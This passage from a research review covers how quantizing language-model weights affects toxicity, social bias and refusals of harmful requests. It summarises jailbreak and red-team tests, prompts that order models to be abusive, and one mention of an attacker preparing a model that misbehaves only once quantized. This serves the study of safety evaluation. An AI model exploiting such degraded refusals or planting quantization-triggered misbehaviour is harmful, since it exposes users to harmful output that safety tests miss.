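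GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each error. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.34 and 0.13, weights must be rounded to multiples of 0.1, and the neuron's two inputs are always equal. When both inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.47. Ordinary rounding turns the weights into 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.40. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the lost 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.17 and rounds to 0.2. The output is then 0.50, so the error falls from 0.07 to 0.03. Inputs in a real layer are only partly correlated, and GPTQ uses their correlations in the calibration text to determine how much of each error to pass on to each remaining weight.

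Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) protects the weights that usually receive large inputs. It multiplies such a weight by a factor before rounding and divides the matching input by the same factor. In the 4-bit example, the weight of 0.04 became 0. If its input is usually 20, it should contribute 0.8 to the output but contributes nothing. Doubling the weight gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1, and halving the input gives 10, so the contribution becomes 1.0 and the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Too large a factor would make this weight the largest in its group, and the other weights would then be rounded more coarsely. AWQ therefore searches for the factors that change the layer's output least.

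SmoothQuant is a method for rounding both weights and activations. Activations are hard to round because a few of them are often far larger than the rest. If a layer's activations include 60 and 0.2, an 8-bit grid has a step of 60/127, about 0.47, and the 0.2 rounds to 0. SmoothQuant might divide the large activation by 12 and multiply its corresponding weights by 12, which leaves their product unchanged. If 5 is then the largest activation, the step is about 0.04 and 0.2 rounds to 0.197. But the scaling makes some weights larger, so the weights become harder to round.

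### Early studies found little change

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested Llama 2 and Vicuna models quantized with GPTQ and AWQ at 3, 4 and 8 bits, and used RealToxicityPrompts to test toxicity. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) summarises the early findings on that benchmark as showing no effect from quantization. Hong and colleagues considered AWQ more robust than GPTQ. Marcuzzi and colleagues point out that Hong's team used only one measure for each aspect of trustworthiness.

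Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compared quantization with pruning, which deletes weights. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and of Tülu 2, which is Llama 2 fine-tuned on instructions. The models continued each prompt greedily for up to 100 tokens, and OpenAI's moderation service scored the text. On ToxiGen, 9.4 per cent of the larger Llama 2 model's continuations were toxic before quantization, compared with 7.4 per cent after quantization with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, 7.7 per cent with 4-bit AWQ and 7.3 per cent with 4-bit GPTQ.

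The team concludes that quantization mostly preserves toxicity. The drop is only two percentage points, but that is a fifth of the original rate. Some of the drop may not be caused by rounding. The 8-bit method lowered toxicity as much as the 4-bit methods did, and so did deleting only the smallest 10 per cent of the weights, which gave a rate of 7.7 per cent. Since mild and severe compression had the same effect, the uncompressed model's score may be the anomaly, for example because the moderation service changed between runs. The average also hides changes in opposite directions. On prompts about women, the toxic share rose from 8.2 per cent to between 9.3 and 11.4, while on prompts about Chinese people it fell from 10.4 to between 5.1 and 6.4.

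The larger Tülu 2 model is a better test of whether quantization undoes detoxification. After fine-tuning, 0.14 per cent of its ordinary continuations were toxic, and after quantization the share was between 0.10 and 0.17 per cent. So 4-bit quantization did not undo the effect of fine-tuning on ordinary continuations, at least in this model.

Pruning had larger effects in both directions. Deleting half of the Llama 2 model's weights with SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the remaining ones, raised the toxic share to 11.7 per cent. Deleting the smallest 60 per cent without adjusting the rest lowered it to 3.3 per cent, but Xu and colleagues note that the output of such models is no longer language.

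### A test that orders the model to be offensive

Marcuzzi and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) report much larger reductions. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and two reasoning models of the same sizes that DeepSeek built from Llama and Qwen models. They tested each model in its original form and in seven quantized forms. For the 3-bit and W4A8 versions, the software rounded the numbers and then converted them back to high precision, which simulates quantization's effect on the text but saves no memory.

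One of the paper's two toxicity tests was BOLD. In the original BOLD study, its Wikipedia openings led to toxic text less than 0.5 per cent of the time, but in this paper LLaMA-3.1-8B started at 88.9 per cent. The instructions in the paper's appendix explain the difference. They tell the model to swear, act evil, disobey its content policy and make every response offensive. A request follows for toxic content about, for instance, a male person, and the program starts the model's reply with the Wikipedia opening.

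The percentages are shares of the continuations left after the team used Llama-3.3-70B to identify and remove empty answers, refusals and nonsense. A continuation counts as toxic if Toxic-BERT scores it at least 0.5. The test therefore measures how abusively a model writes when it follows an instruction to be abusive, and gives little information about how often it insults anyone unprompted.

The second test, DT-Toxicity, is even harsher. The model receives the same instructions, must adopt an identity such as "female" or "Muslim", and continues an abusive passage written by GPT-4. Each cell below gives the share of toxic outputs on BOLD, then on DT-Toxicity.

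| Version | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 / 98.8 | 56.5 / 87.8 | 53.8 / 51.7 | 12.6 / 78.7 |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 88.2 / 99.0 | 55.7 / 88.4 | 51.5 / 59.9 | 11.5 / 82.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 76.6 / 92.2 | 50.4 / 83.8 | 39.8 / 54.7 | 9.8 / 80.4 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 52.4 / 74.7 | 19.4 / 47.4 | 21.1 / 58.9 | 17.2 / 76.1 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 89.4 / 99.0 | 57.8 / 87.9 | 50.4 / 53.1 | 11.4 / 80.2 |
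| GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0 / 97.9 | 25.6 / 51.9 | 42.3 / 39.8 | 7.1 / 59.5 |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 87.1 / 98.9 | 30.2 / 80.7 | 51.5 / 41.2 | 9.0 / 72.4 |
| SmoothQuant, W4A8 | 24.8 / 67.0 | 24.7 / 43.8 | 19.5 / 50.7 | 11.8 / 84.5 |

Storing only the weights at 8 bits had little effect on toxicity in most cases. At lower precision, the two ordinary chat models' toxicity fell on both tests, sometimes by more than half. The effect depends on the combination of model and quantization method as well as the number of bits. With 4-bit GPTQ, the toxic share of Qwen's output on BOLD fell from 56.5 to 25.6 per cent, while LLaMA's fell only from 88.9 to 87.0 per cent.

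Results for the reasoning models are less consistent. DeepSeek Qwen 14B's toxicity on BOLD rose from 12.6 to 17.2 per cent at 3 bits, but the increase was not statistically significant. On DT-Toxicity, DeepSeek Llama 8B became significantly more toxic with AWQ at every precision. Only a minority of the reasoning models' texts passed the judge (14 per cent of DeepSeek Qwen's on BOLD and 5 per cent on DT-Toxicity), so these figures come from an unusual selection of their output.

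A model's toxicity before quantization also limits how much it can increase. LLaMA-3.1-8B started at 98.8 per cent on DT-Toxicity, which left little room for a rise. The significant increases all occurred in the two reasoning models, which started lower.

The significance tests show only that two particular models respond differently to these prompts. The team made one quantized copy for each setting and ran each copy once. Every prompt contains nearly the same instructions, so a small shift in how a model reacts to them can affect thousands of texts in the same way. The largest AWQ increase for DeepSeek Llama 8B came at 8 bits, where the model's MMLU score was almost unchanged. Differences of that size may well vary from one quantized copy to another.

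### Why would rounding make a model less abusive?

One possible explanation is that quantization damages the model, which makes it worse at writing insults. The next table compares toxicity on BOLD with three possible signs of damage: accuracy on MMLU, the share of texts that passed the judge, and average length in tokens.

| Model | Version | Toxic | MMLU | Passed the judge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
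| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original | 88.9% | 63.1% | 98.5% | 220 |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 76.6% | 64.8% | 92.5% | 165 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0% | 58.5% | 98.7% | 232 |
| | AWQ, 3-bit | 52.4% | 42.6% | 75.9% | 120 |
| | SmoothQuant, W4A8 | 24.8% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 56.5% | 79.7% | 93.3% | 130 |
| | AWQ, 3-bit | 19.4% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 95 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 25.6% | 79.2% | 88.9% | 116 |
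| | SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 30.2% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 130 |
| | SmoothQuant, W4A8 | 24.7% | 75.1% | 67.4% | 148 |

Lost capability could explain the lower toxicity of LLaMA with 3-bit AWQ, whose MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 42.6 per cent. It does not explain the result for Qwen with 4-bit GPTQ, whose toxicity fell by more than half while its MMLU score fell by half a point. LLaMA's two 4-bit versions are evidence against this explanation, since the AWQ version scored higher on MMLU than the GPTQ version but was less toxic.

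Shorter texts also leave less room for insults. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this by limiting the original LLaMA and Qwen models to 50, 100 or 150 tokens. At comparable lengths, the original models were still more toxic than the quantized ones. Cutting off a long text is not quite the same as writing a short one, but Qwen's results support the team's conclusion. Its W8A8 version wrote texts of the same average length as the original model's, and its W4A8 version wrote longer ones, yet both versions were far less toxic than the original.

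Removing refusals and nonsense prevents them from counting as harmless text, but it could distort the comparison if most of the removed texts would have been toxic. With W4A8, 51.2 per cent of LLaMA's texts passed and 24.8 per cent of those were toxic, which is about 13 per cent of all its texts. If every removed text had been toxic, the total would be 61 per cent, below the original model's 88 per cent. The same worst-case calculation gives 34 per cent for Qwen with 4-bit GPTQ, against at least 53 per cent for the original. Removing texts therefore can't explain either reduction. It could in principle explain the reduction for Qwen with 3-bit AWQ, because nearly half of the texts were removed.

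A quantized model may instead be worse at following the instructions to swear. *UNICOMP*, a comparison of compression methods by von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), provides an indirect check. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, stayed at 28.3 per cent with 4-bit AWQ and fell to 25.3 per cent with 4-bit GPTQ, but the AWQ version was the one that became clearly less abusive in the toxicity test. IFBench tests other kinds of instruction and the two teams used different software, so the comparison is evidence against only the simplest form of the explanation.

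The calibration text may also matter. GPTQ and AWQ keep errors small on that text, which is normally ordinary prose, so errors could be larger on abusive text. That would explain how a model can keep its exam score while becoming somewhat less fluent at producing profanity. None of these studies tested this idea, though repeating the quantization with abusive calibration text would be straightforward.

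The two examples printed by Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that some of the reduction in toxicity scores comes from a change in vocabulary. On BOLD, the original LLaMA model's text was a long string of insults about an actor, including a strong swear word, and scored 0.93. The 3-bit version's text called him useless and his performances nauseating, but contained no swearing and scored 0.41. On DT-Toxicity, a similar pair of texts scored 0.99 and 0.34. The quantized texts count as non-toxic because they score below 0.5, yet most people would call them insulting. Two examples cannot show how common this is, but human ratings or a classifier for veiled hostility would help to find out.

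For ordinary prompts, the paper reports sentiment but not toxicity. When the models were simply told to continue a BOLD opening, LLaMA's sentiment score fell from 74.3 to 66.0 at 3 bits and Qwen's from 88.4 to 87.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The team describes the general pattern as a shift from positive towards neutral. This gives no sign that quantized models turn hostile on their own, but a handful of toxic texts among thousands would hardly affect the average.

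### Stereotypes and unfair decisions

Less swearing does not mean that a model treats groups of people more fairly. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that stereotypes and unfair decisions tended to increase under quantization when they measured them in generated answers. One of their tests was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a man and a woman visit a domestic violence centre, and the model has to say which of them was a victim. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. The bias score is

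$$100 \times \frac{n_{\text{stereotype}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{n_{\text{all}}},$$

where the $n$ are counts of answers that follow the stereotype, contradict it, or are of any kind. LLaMA's score rose from 3.8 to 13.0 with 3-bit AWQ and to between 5.7 and 7.0 with the other AWQ and GPTQ versions. Qwen's stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 throughout.

The evidence on unfair decisions is weaker. When asked who should receive a donated kidney, more strongly quantized models were less likely to decline to choose between groups. But this test has only 140 prompts, and DeepSeek Llama 8B gave no usable answer to 91 per cent of them with W4A8. In a test of income predictions with 200 prompts, the gap between LLaMA's predictions for men and women was 6.1 points without quantization, 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ and 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ, which looks more like noise than a trend.

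Some measures of bias seem to improve after quantization. On pairs of sentences from Reddit, DeepSeek Llama 8B gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 72.2 per cent of cases before quantization and 61.7 per cent after 3-bit AWQ. A model with no preference would score 50. The researchers attribute the improvement to greater uncertainty, because the quantized model had become worse at predicting both kinds of sentence, and random errors in the two probabilities push the score towards 50.

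von Rad and colleagues also find that a model can keep its knowledge and do worse on BBQ. LLaMA-3.1-8B's MMLU score stayed at 61.4 per cent with 4-bit GPTQ, while its BBQ score, where higher is better, fell from 79.2 to 72.9. With 4-bit AWQ it fell to 76.1, and with 8-bit SmoothQuant to 56.8. The last result is surprising for an 8-bit method, and Marcuzzi and colleagues saw no comparable damage at that setting, so the software or its settings may be partly responsible.

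The largest of these studies did not find a general increase in bias. Hua and colleagues made 50 quantized versions of 10 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and compared them with the originals on 13 datasets. After correction for multiple testing, only 11.4 per cent of the changes in overall bias scores were significant, and increases were about as common as decreases. Larger models were no more stable than small ones. Precision mattered more than size, as 2 per cent of the scores changed significantly with 8-bit weights, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for the 4-bit methods.

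BBQ results depend heavily on how the models are questioned. Hua and colleagues found that quantization hardly changed overall BBQ scores. They counted the option whose words had the highest average probability as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one. The models gave almost no probability to "can't be determined", so there was little tendency to withhold judgement for quantization to weaken. Marcuzzi and colleagues had the models reason before answering. In their tests, LLaMA's low score before quantization is consistent with a tendency to withhold judgement, which quantization could weaken.

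A stable average can also hide many individual changes. If 100 of 1,000 answers change from biased to unbiased and another 100 change the other way, the overall score stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. Hua and colleagues found such reversals in up to 21 per cent of responses on datasets whose overall scores had not changed significantly. Uncertain answers were the most likely to change. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, an error of 0.1 in the difference between their logits is enough to reverse its choice, whereas probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would require an error of nearly 3.

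The 21 per cent figure comes from conversations that the classifier Llama Guard 3 rated for harm. On two of the other text-generation datasets, the team found that many of the classifier's reported changes were false alarms, so some reversals may be classifier errors.

Averages can also hide changes for particular groups. On BBQ, the share of biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 percentage points in one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B, while the share of biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. These extremes come from different models, although the paper presents them as a spread of up to 33 points within one model. Xu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Llama-2-13B, where 4-bit AWQ raised the BBQ bias score for age by 10.6 points and lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.5.

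## Does quantization weaken a model's refusals?

Some 4-bit chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests than the originals, some refuse more, and many hardly change. The effect depends on the particular quantized copy, and ordinary quality tests can miss it. A low toxicity score doesn't show that a model still refuses harmful requests, because a harmful answer can be polite.

### Less abuse, more compliance

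Suppose a chat model and its quantized copy each receive the same 100 harmful requests. The original refuses 80 and answers 20, ten of them in abusive language. The copy refuses 60 and answers 40, eight of them abusively. The copy complies twice as often, but the abusive share of its answers is 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the original.

Refusal and abusive wording also depend on different parts of a reply. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites evidence that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens. If refusing and complying are almost equally likely at that point, a small rounding error can turn a refusal into full compliance. Abusive wording depends on many tokens throughout the reply, so a single error matters less.

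The toxicity test in the previous section could not have detected weaker refusals, because it left refusals out of the toxic share. The four main studies below measured refusals but not toxicity, so nobody has yet shown changes in both toxicity and refusals in the same quantized model.

### When quality holds and refusals fall

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes good answers. The study covered 51 combinations of model and precision. Six are models with one to seven billion weights at their highest available precision, and the other 45 are quantized versions of them. Eleven of the quantized versions use 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. The rest belong to a seven-level series in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on laptops.

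Kadadekar paired measures of quality with measures of safety in 36 ways and calculated, for each of six models, whether the two rose and fell together across the model's versions. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Chance alone could produce this pattern, because each correlation is based on only a handful of versions. If quality and safety were unrelated, the six correlations in a pairing would have mixed signs in 31 of 32 cases. The probability of mixed signs in all 36 pairings would then be about 32 per cent if the pairings were independent, and is probably higher because they overlap. The result therefore doesn't show that quality and safety have opposite relationships in different models, but it gives developers no reason to use one as a substitute for the other.

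Individual cases are more informative. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by 20.9 percentage points, but its BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, did not change. A developer who checked only quality would have approved this version. Kadadekar found nine such cases, in which quality fell by no more than two points while refusals fell by at least ten. A tenth case narrowly missed the quality limit.

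In the table, the digit after "Q" is roughly the number of bits per weight. The third column gives the largest change in refusals, in either direction, measured with Gemma 3 12B as the judge model.

| Format | Versions | Largest change in refusals (points) | Cases where quality held but refusals fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
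| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

Bit width alone can't explain these results, since Q4_K_M also uses roughly 4 bits and hardly changed any model's refusals.

The third and last columns use different measures of refusal, which don't always agree. One Q3_K_S version counts as a case because its refusals fell by 13.6 points, but Gemma's labels show no change above 8.2 points at that level, which is below the study's limit of ten. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9 per cent of them. Kadadekar reports that all ten cases remained after the relabelling, but no person checked the labels.

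Perplexity can also fail to reflect a loss of refusals. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the numbers a model stores about earlier tokens rather than its weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent.

Quantization may weaken refusals less in larger models, but a comparison of two models is too small to show an effect of size. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that attacks from one test set succeeded 4.4 points more often after quantization on a model with 7 billion weights and 0.7 points less often on one with 13 billion.

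### Comparing rounding with other errors of the same size

To test whether any change to the weights as large as a 4-bit rounding error would affect refusals, Kaya built artificial versions of two models with errors of the same size in different patterns. Let $W$ be the original weights, $\hat W$ the 4-bit ones and $E = \hat W - W$ the rounding error. The mirror version is $W - E$, and the scaled versions are $W + aE$ for some number $a$. The shuffled versions move the errors to other weights in the same group, and the Gaussian versions replace them with random noise of the same overall size.

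The four weights from the previous section, 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, illustrate the construction:

| Version | Errors | Resulting weights | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | 0, 0.02, −0.01, −0.04 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 | – |
| Mirror | 0, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.70, −0.34, 0.12, 0.08 | The size of each error, but not its sign |
| Shuffled | −0.04, 0, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.66, −0.32, 0.13, 0.03 | The set of errors, but not their places |
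| Gaussian | 0.03, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02 | 0.73, −0.34, 0.13, 0.02 | Only the overall size |
| Half-size | 0, 0.01, −0.005, −0.02 | 0.70, −0.31, 0.105, 0.02 | The pattern, at half the size |

The squared errors add up to 0.0021 in each of the first four rows. If only the size of the error matters, these versions should all change refusals in the same way. If the exact pattern matters, the shuffled and Gaussian versions should have close to zero effect on average, and the mirror version should have the opposite effect.

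Kaya first measured how ordinary 4-bit rounding affected Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In one test, each model continued a reply that already began by complying with a harmful request, and a judge model labelled the continuation. The share labelled harmful rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and did not change significantly for the other two models. In another test, the models wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of these prompts before quantization and 34.8 per cent afterwards.

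The quantized Llama had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2 per cent, up from 9.5 per cent), although Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory.

The artificial versions of these two models gave the following changes in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
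|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half-size error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double-size error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The exact pattern of the errors matters more than their size. The six shuffled and Gaussian versions shift by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama. By this estimate, the size of the errors accounts for only about 6 per cent of Qwen's shift and 11 per cent of Llama's. The part of the shift that reverses when the errors change sign, calculated as half the difference between the real version and its mirror, is 4.6 of Qwen's 6.2 points and 7.0 of Llama's 10.3.

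Llama's six artificial versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real shift is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average (2.8 for Qwen), so these results do not show that rounding is a special kind of damage. Many patterns of error may push a model towards or away from refusing. Ordinary rounding produces one of them, and other quantizers produce others. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift, at +4.8 points, but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither.

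Even the same quantization method can have opposite effects on the same model. After GPTQ quantization, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by about 21 points in Kadadekar's study, but in Kaya's study the model became safer, with its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts falling by 5.2 points. The two studies used different prompts and different quantization software.

The half-size version of Llama shows that a quality test might reveal little about changes in refusal. Its average loss on harmless replies rose by only 0.005 per token, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Internal measurements did not help much either. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, and Kadadekar found that this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every quantized version tested, including those that had lost most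 of their refusals. Kaya found that some versions had moved almost as far along the refusal direction as the real 4-bit model without any change in behaviour.

The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, which gave an estimate of 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and the judge model tended to count them as harmless. The shift is in the same direction in Kaya's labels and the judge model's, but Kaya was the only human annotator.

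### How much of the change comes from the detector?

Studies often detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". If quantization changes how a model words its refusals, this method may miss more of them, and the measured refusal rate may fall even though the model refuses just as often. In Kadadekar's data, the versions whose refusals fell most also tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways.

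Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, separate the true change from the change in the detector's errors. Let $\pi_f$ and $\pi_q$ be the true refusal rates before and after quantization, and $s_f$ and $s_q$ the shares of refusals that the detector finds. If it never mistakes another answer for a refusal, the measured change is

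$$s_q\pi_q - s_f\pi_f = s_f(\pi_q - \pi_f) + (s_q - s_f)\,\pi_q.$$

Suppose the model refuses 60 per cent of requests at both precisions, but the detector finds 90 per cent of the refusals before quantization and 80 per cent afterwards. The measured refusal rate then falls from 54 to 48 per cent, although the model refuses just as often. A detector that finds 80 per cent of refusals at both precisions would make a real change look smaller, but it wouldn't create a false one.

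Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt harmful instructions. Their first keyword detector had two serious faults: it did not recognise the curly apostrophe in one model family's "can't", and it checked only the first 200 characters. After fixing these, they had two people label 100 responses, 90 of them to AdvBench. Abbas and colleagues sorted all the AdvBench responses into four groups by how the detector and Llama Guard classified them, then used the human labels to estimate the true rates in each group.

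| Measure, averaged over eight models | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected keyword detector | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusals, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusals, calibrated with human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, calibrated with human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

Quantization still weakens refusals after correction, but by less than the detector recorded. Of the 4.7 points the detector recorded, about 2.6 were new harmful answers, 1.0 were answers that neither refused nor helped, and 1.1 were detector error.

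The estimate assumes that the human-labelled rates within each group would be the same before and after quantization. If the true rate of harmful compliance in every group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16, the rise would disappear. The labelled sample is much too small to rule this out. The two annotators also agreed only modestly before they settled their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

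The averages hide large differences between models. By the corrected detector, SmolLM2-1.7B failed to refuse 18.5 points more often at 4 bits, while Llama-3.2-1B changed by only 0.4 points. Kadadekar had measured falls of 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ for Llama-3.2-1B. Differences in the quantizer, the software or the chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins) may explain some of that gap. The BERTScores of the AWQ and GPTQ versions also rose by more than eight points, which is odd for a damaged model and suggests that something besides rounding had changed.

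Several apparent effects on other abilities disappeared when the team scored the answers differently. In HaluEval, for example, the model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one. At 4 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy rose by 9.8 points when the team scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, but by an insignificant 0.8 points when they summed the log-probabilities. It fell by 13.6 points when the model had to pick a letter. Across the tests, ten changes in accuracy were significant under per-token averaging, but only one remained significant under both other ways of scoring the answer text.

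The main change in two models was that they answered "no" more often. This also made them seem worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy, but correcting for it showed that neither had become worse.

### Multiple-choice and free-form tests

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B's answers to multiple-choice questions with its written answers. The table below has separate columns for AWQ and INT4 (plain 4-bit rounding). On DeceptionBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain deceptive and otherwise harmful requests, a higher figure means more compliance.

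| Test | Type | Original | 8-bit | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | Multiple choice | 71.6% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| BBQ, accuracy | Multiple choice | 42.0% | 43.7% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | Multiple choice | 51.5% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| InFoBench, instructions followed | Written answer | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| DeceptionBench, compliance | Written answer | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
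| SORRY-Bench, compliance | Written answer | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

The multiple-choice results gave little sign that quantization harmed safety more than general ability. In the written answers, INT4 raised compliance with deceptive requests by 11 points and hardly affected instruction following. The rise on SORRY-Bench is weaker evidence, because it was only 13 of 300 prompts and AWQ lowered compliance. Format may not be the only cause of the difference between the multiple-choice and written results, because the two kinds of test also measure different behavior. A model can choose the unbiased answer from a list and still agree to write something harmful.

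Qwen3-1.7B's results show why coherence matters. With INT4 quantization, its compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7 to 77.6 per cent, but the share of replies that got stuck in repetition rose from 3.1 to 42.0 per cent. When asked for an insult, the model kept repeating itself about "insinuating" something, neither refusing nor producing an insult.

The two INT4 figures add up to 119.6 per cent, so at least 19.6 per cent of the replies counted as both incoherent and compliant. At most 58.0 per cent were coherent and compliant, compared with at least 53.6 per cent for the original model. Compliance rose by 21 points overall, but coherent compliance rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen. A repetitive reply can still contain harmful material before the loop begins, but a single compliance rate doesn't show how often that happens.

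### What a sound comparison needs

Both versions should receive the same prompts, and the analysis should compare them prompt by prompt. If $b$ of $n$ prompts change from refusal to compliance and $c$ change the other way, then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{share changed} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, the model switched from refusal to compliance on 13 of 400 prompts and from compliance to refusal on 54. Such an uneven split would rarely occur by chance. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a nearly even split for Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of other models' answers. Rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37 per cent of its decisions, but 94 changed in one direction and 96 in the other, so its accuracy stayed the same.

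The choice of prompts also affects how many answers change. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that one model, before quantization, gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3 per cent of the test questions. Those questions accounted for 86 per cent of the changed answers under one 4-bit format and all of them under one 8-bit format. A test set full of borderline requests will therefore make a model look less stable.

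Tests need to run each prompt with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws during sampling. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety* (2025), gave four chat models 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five seeds each. For between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts, the unquantized models refused in some runs and complied in others. In Kaya's study, two sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9 per cent of prompts, almost as often as a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit version. According to Abbas and colleagues, Prasad and Pal found in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) that temperature affected safety more than 4-bit quantization did in most models.

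The input has to be identical across runs, including the chat template. Llama's template inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to keep the text the same from day to day. Each batch should also contain the same prompts. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of the prompts under LLM.int8(), only 4 per cent of SmolLM2-1.7B's responses stayed identical and 35 of 520 refusal labels changed. At 16 bits, 92 per cent stayed identical and one label changed.

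An evaluation should count refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent replies separately, and people should label a sample of replies from each precision. That sample should include many replies whose detector label changed after quantization, since these show most directly whether the detector works differently on the quantized model's output. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look safest. Developers also have to test the quantized file itself, since an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

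Finally, the comparison needs a noise baseline. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the judge's label on 3.0 to 10.1 per cent of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate, so a changed label on one prompt is weak evidence of harm. But 8-bit versions have much smaller errors than 4-bit ones, so they may understate the noise. Artificial versions with 4-bit-sized errors are a better baseline, but they varied so much in Llama that six are too few for a precise estimate. To draw conclusions about a quantization method rather than a single file, researchers would also need to quantize the model several times with that method, for example using different calibration texts.

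## Does a model's training change what quantization does to it?

How a model is trained affects how much it degrades when its weights are rounded. Most of the evidence concerns how well the quantized model predicts text, how strongly it favors stereotypes, and whether it reproduces facts that further training had suppressed. Researchers have hardly studied the effect on toxic output, so these results bear on detoxification only indirectly.

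### Social bias during pre-training

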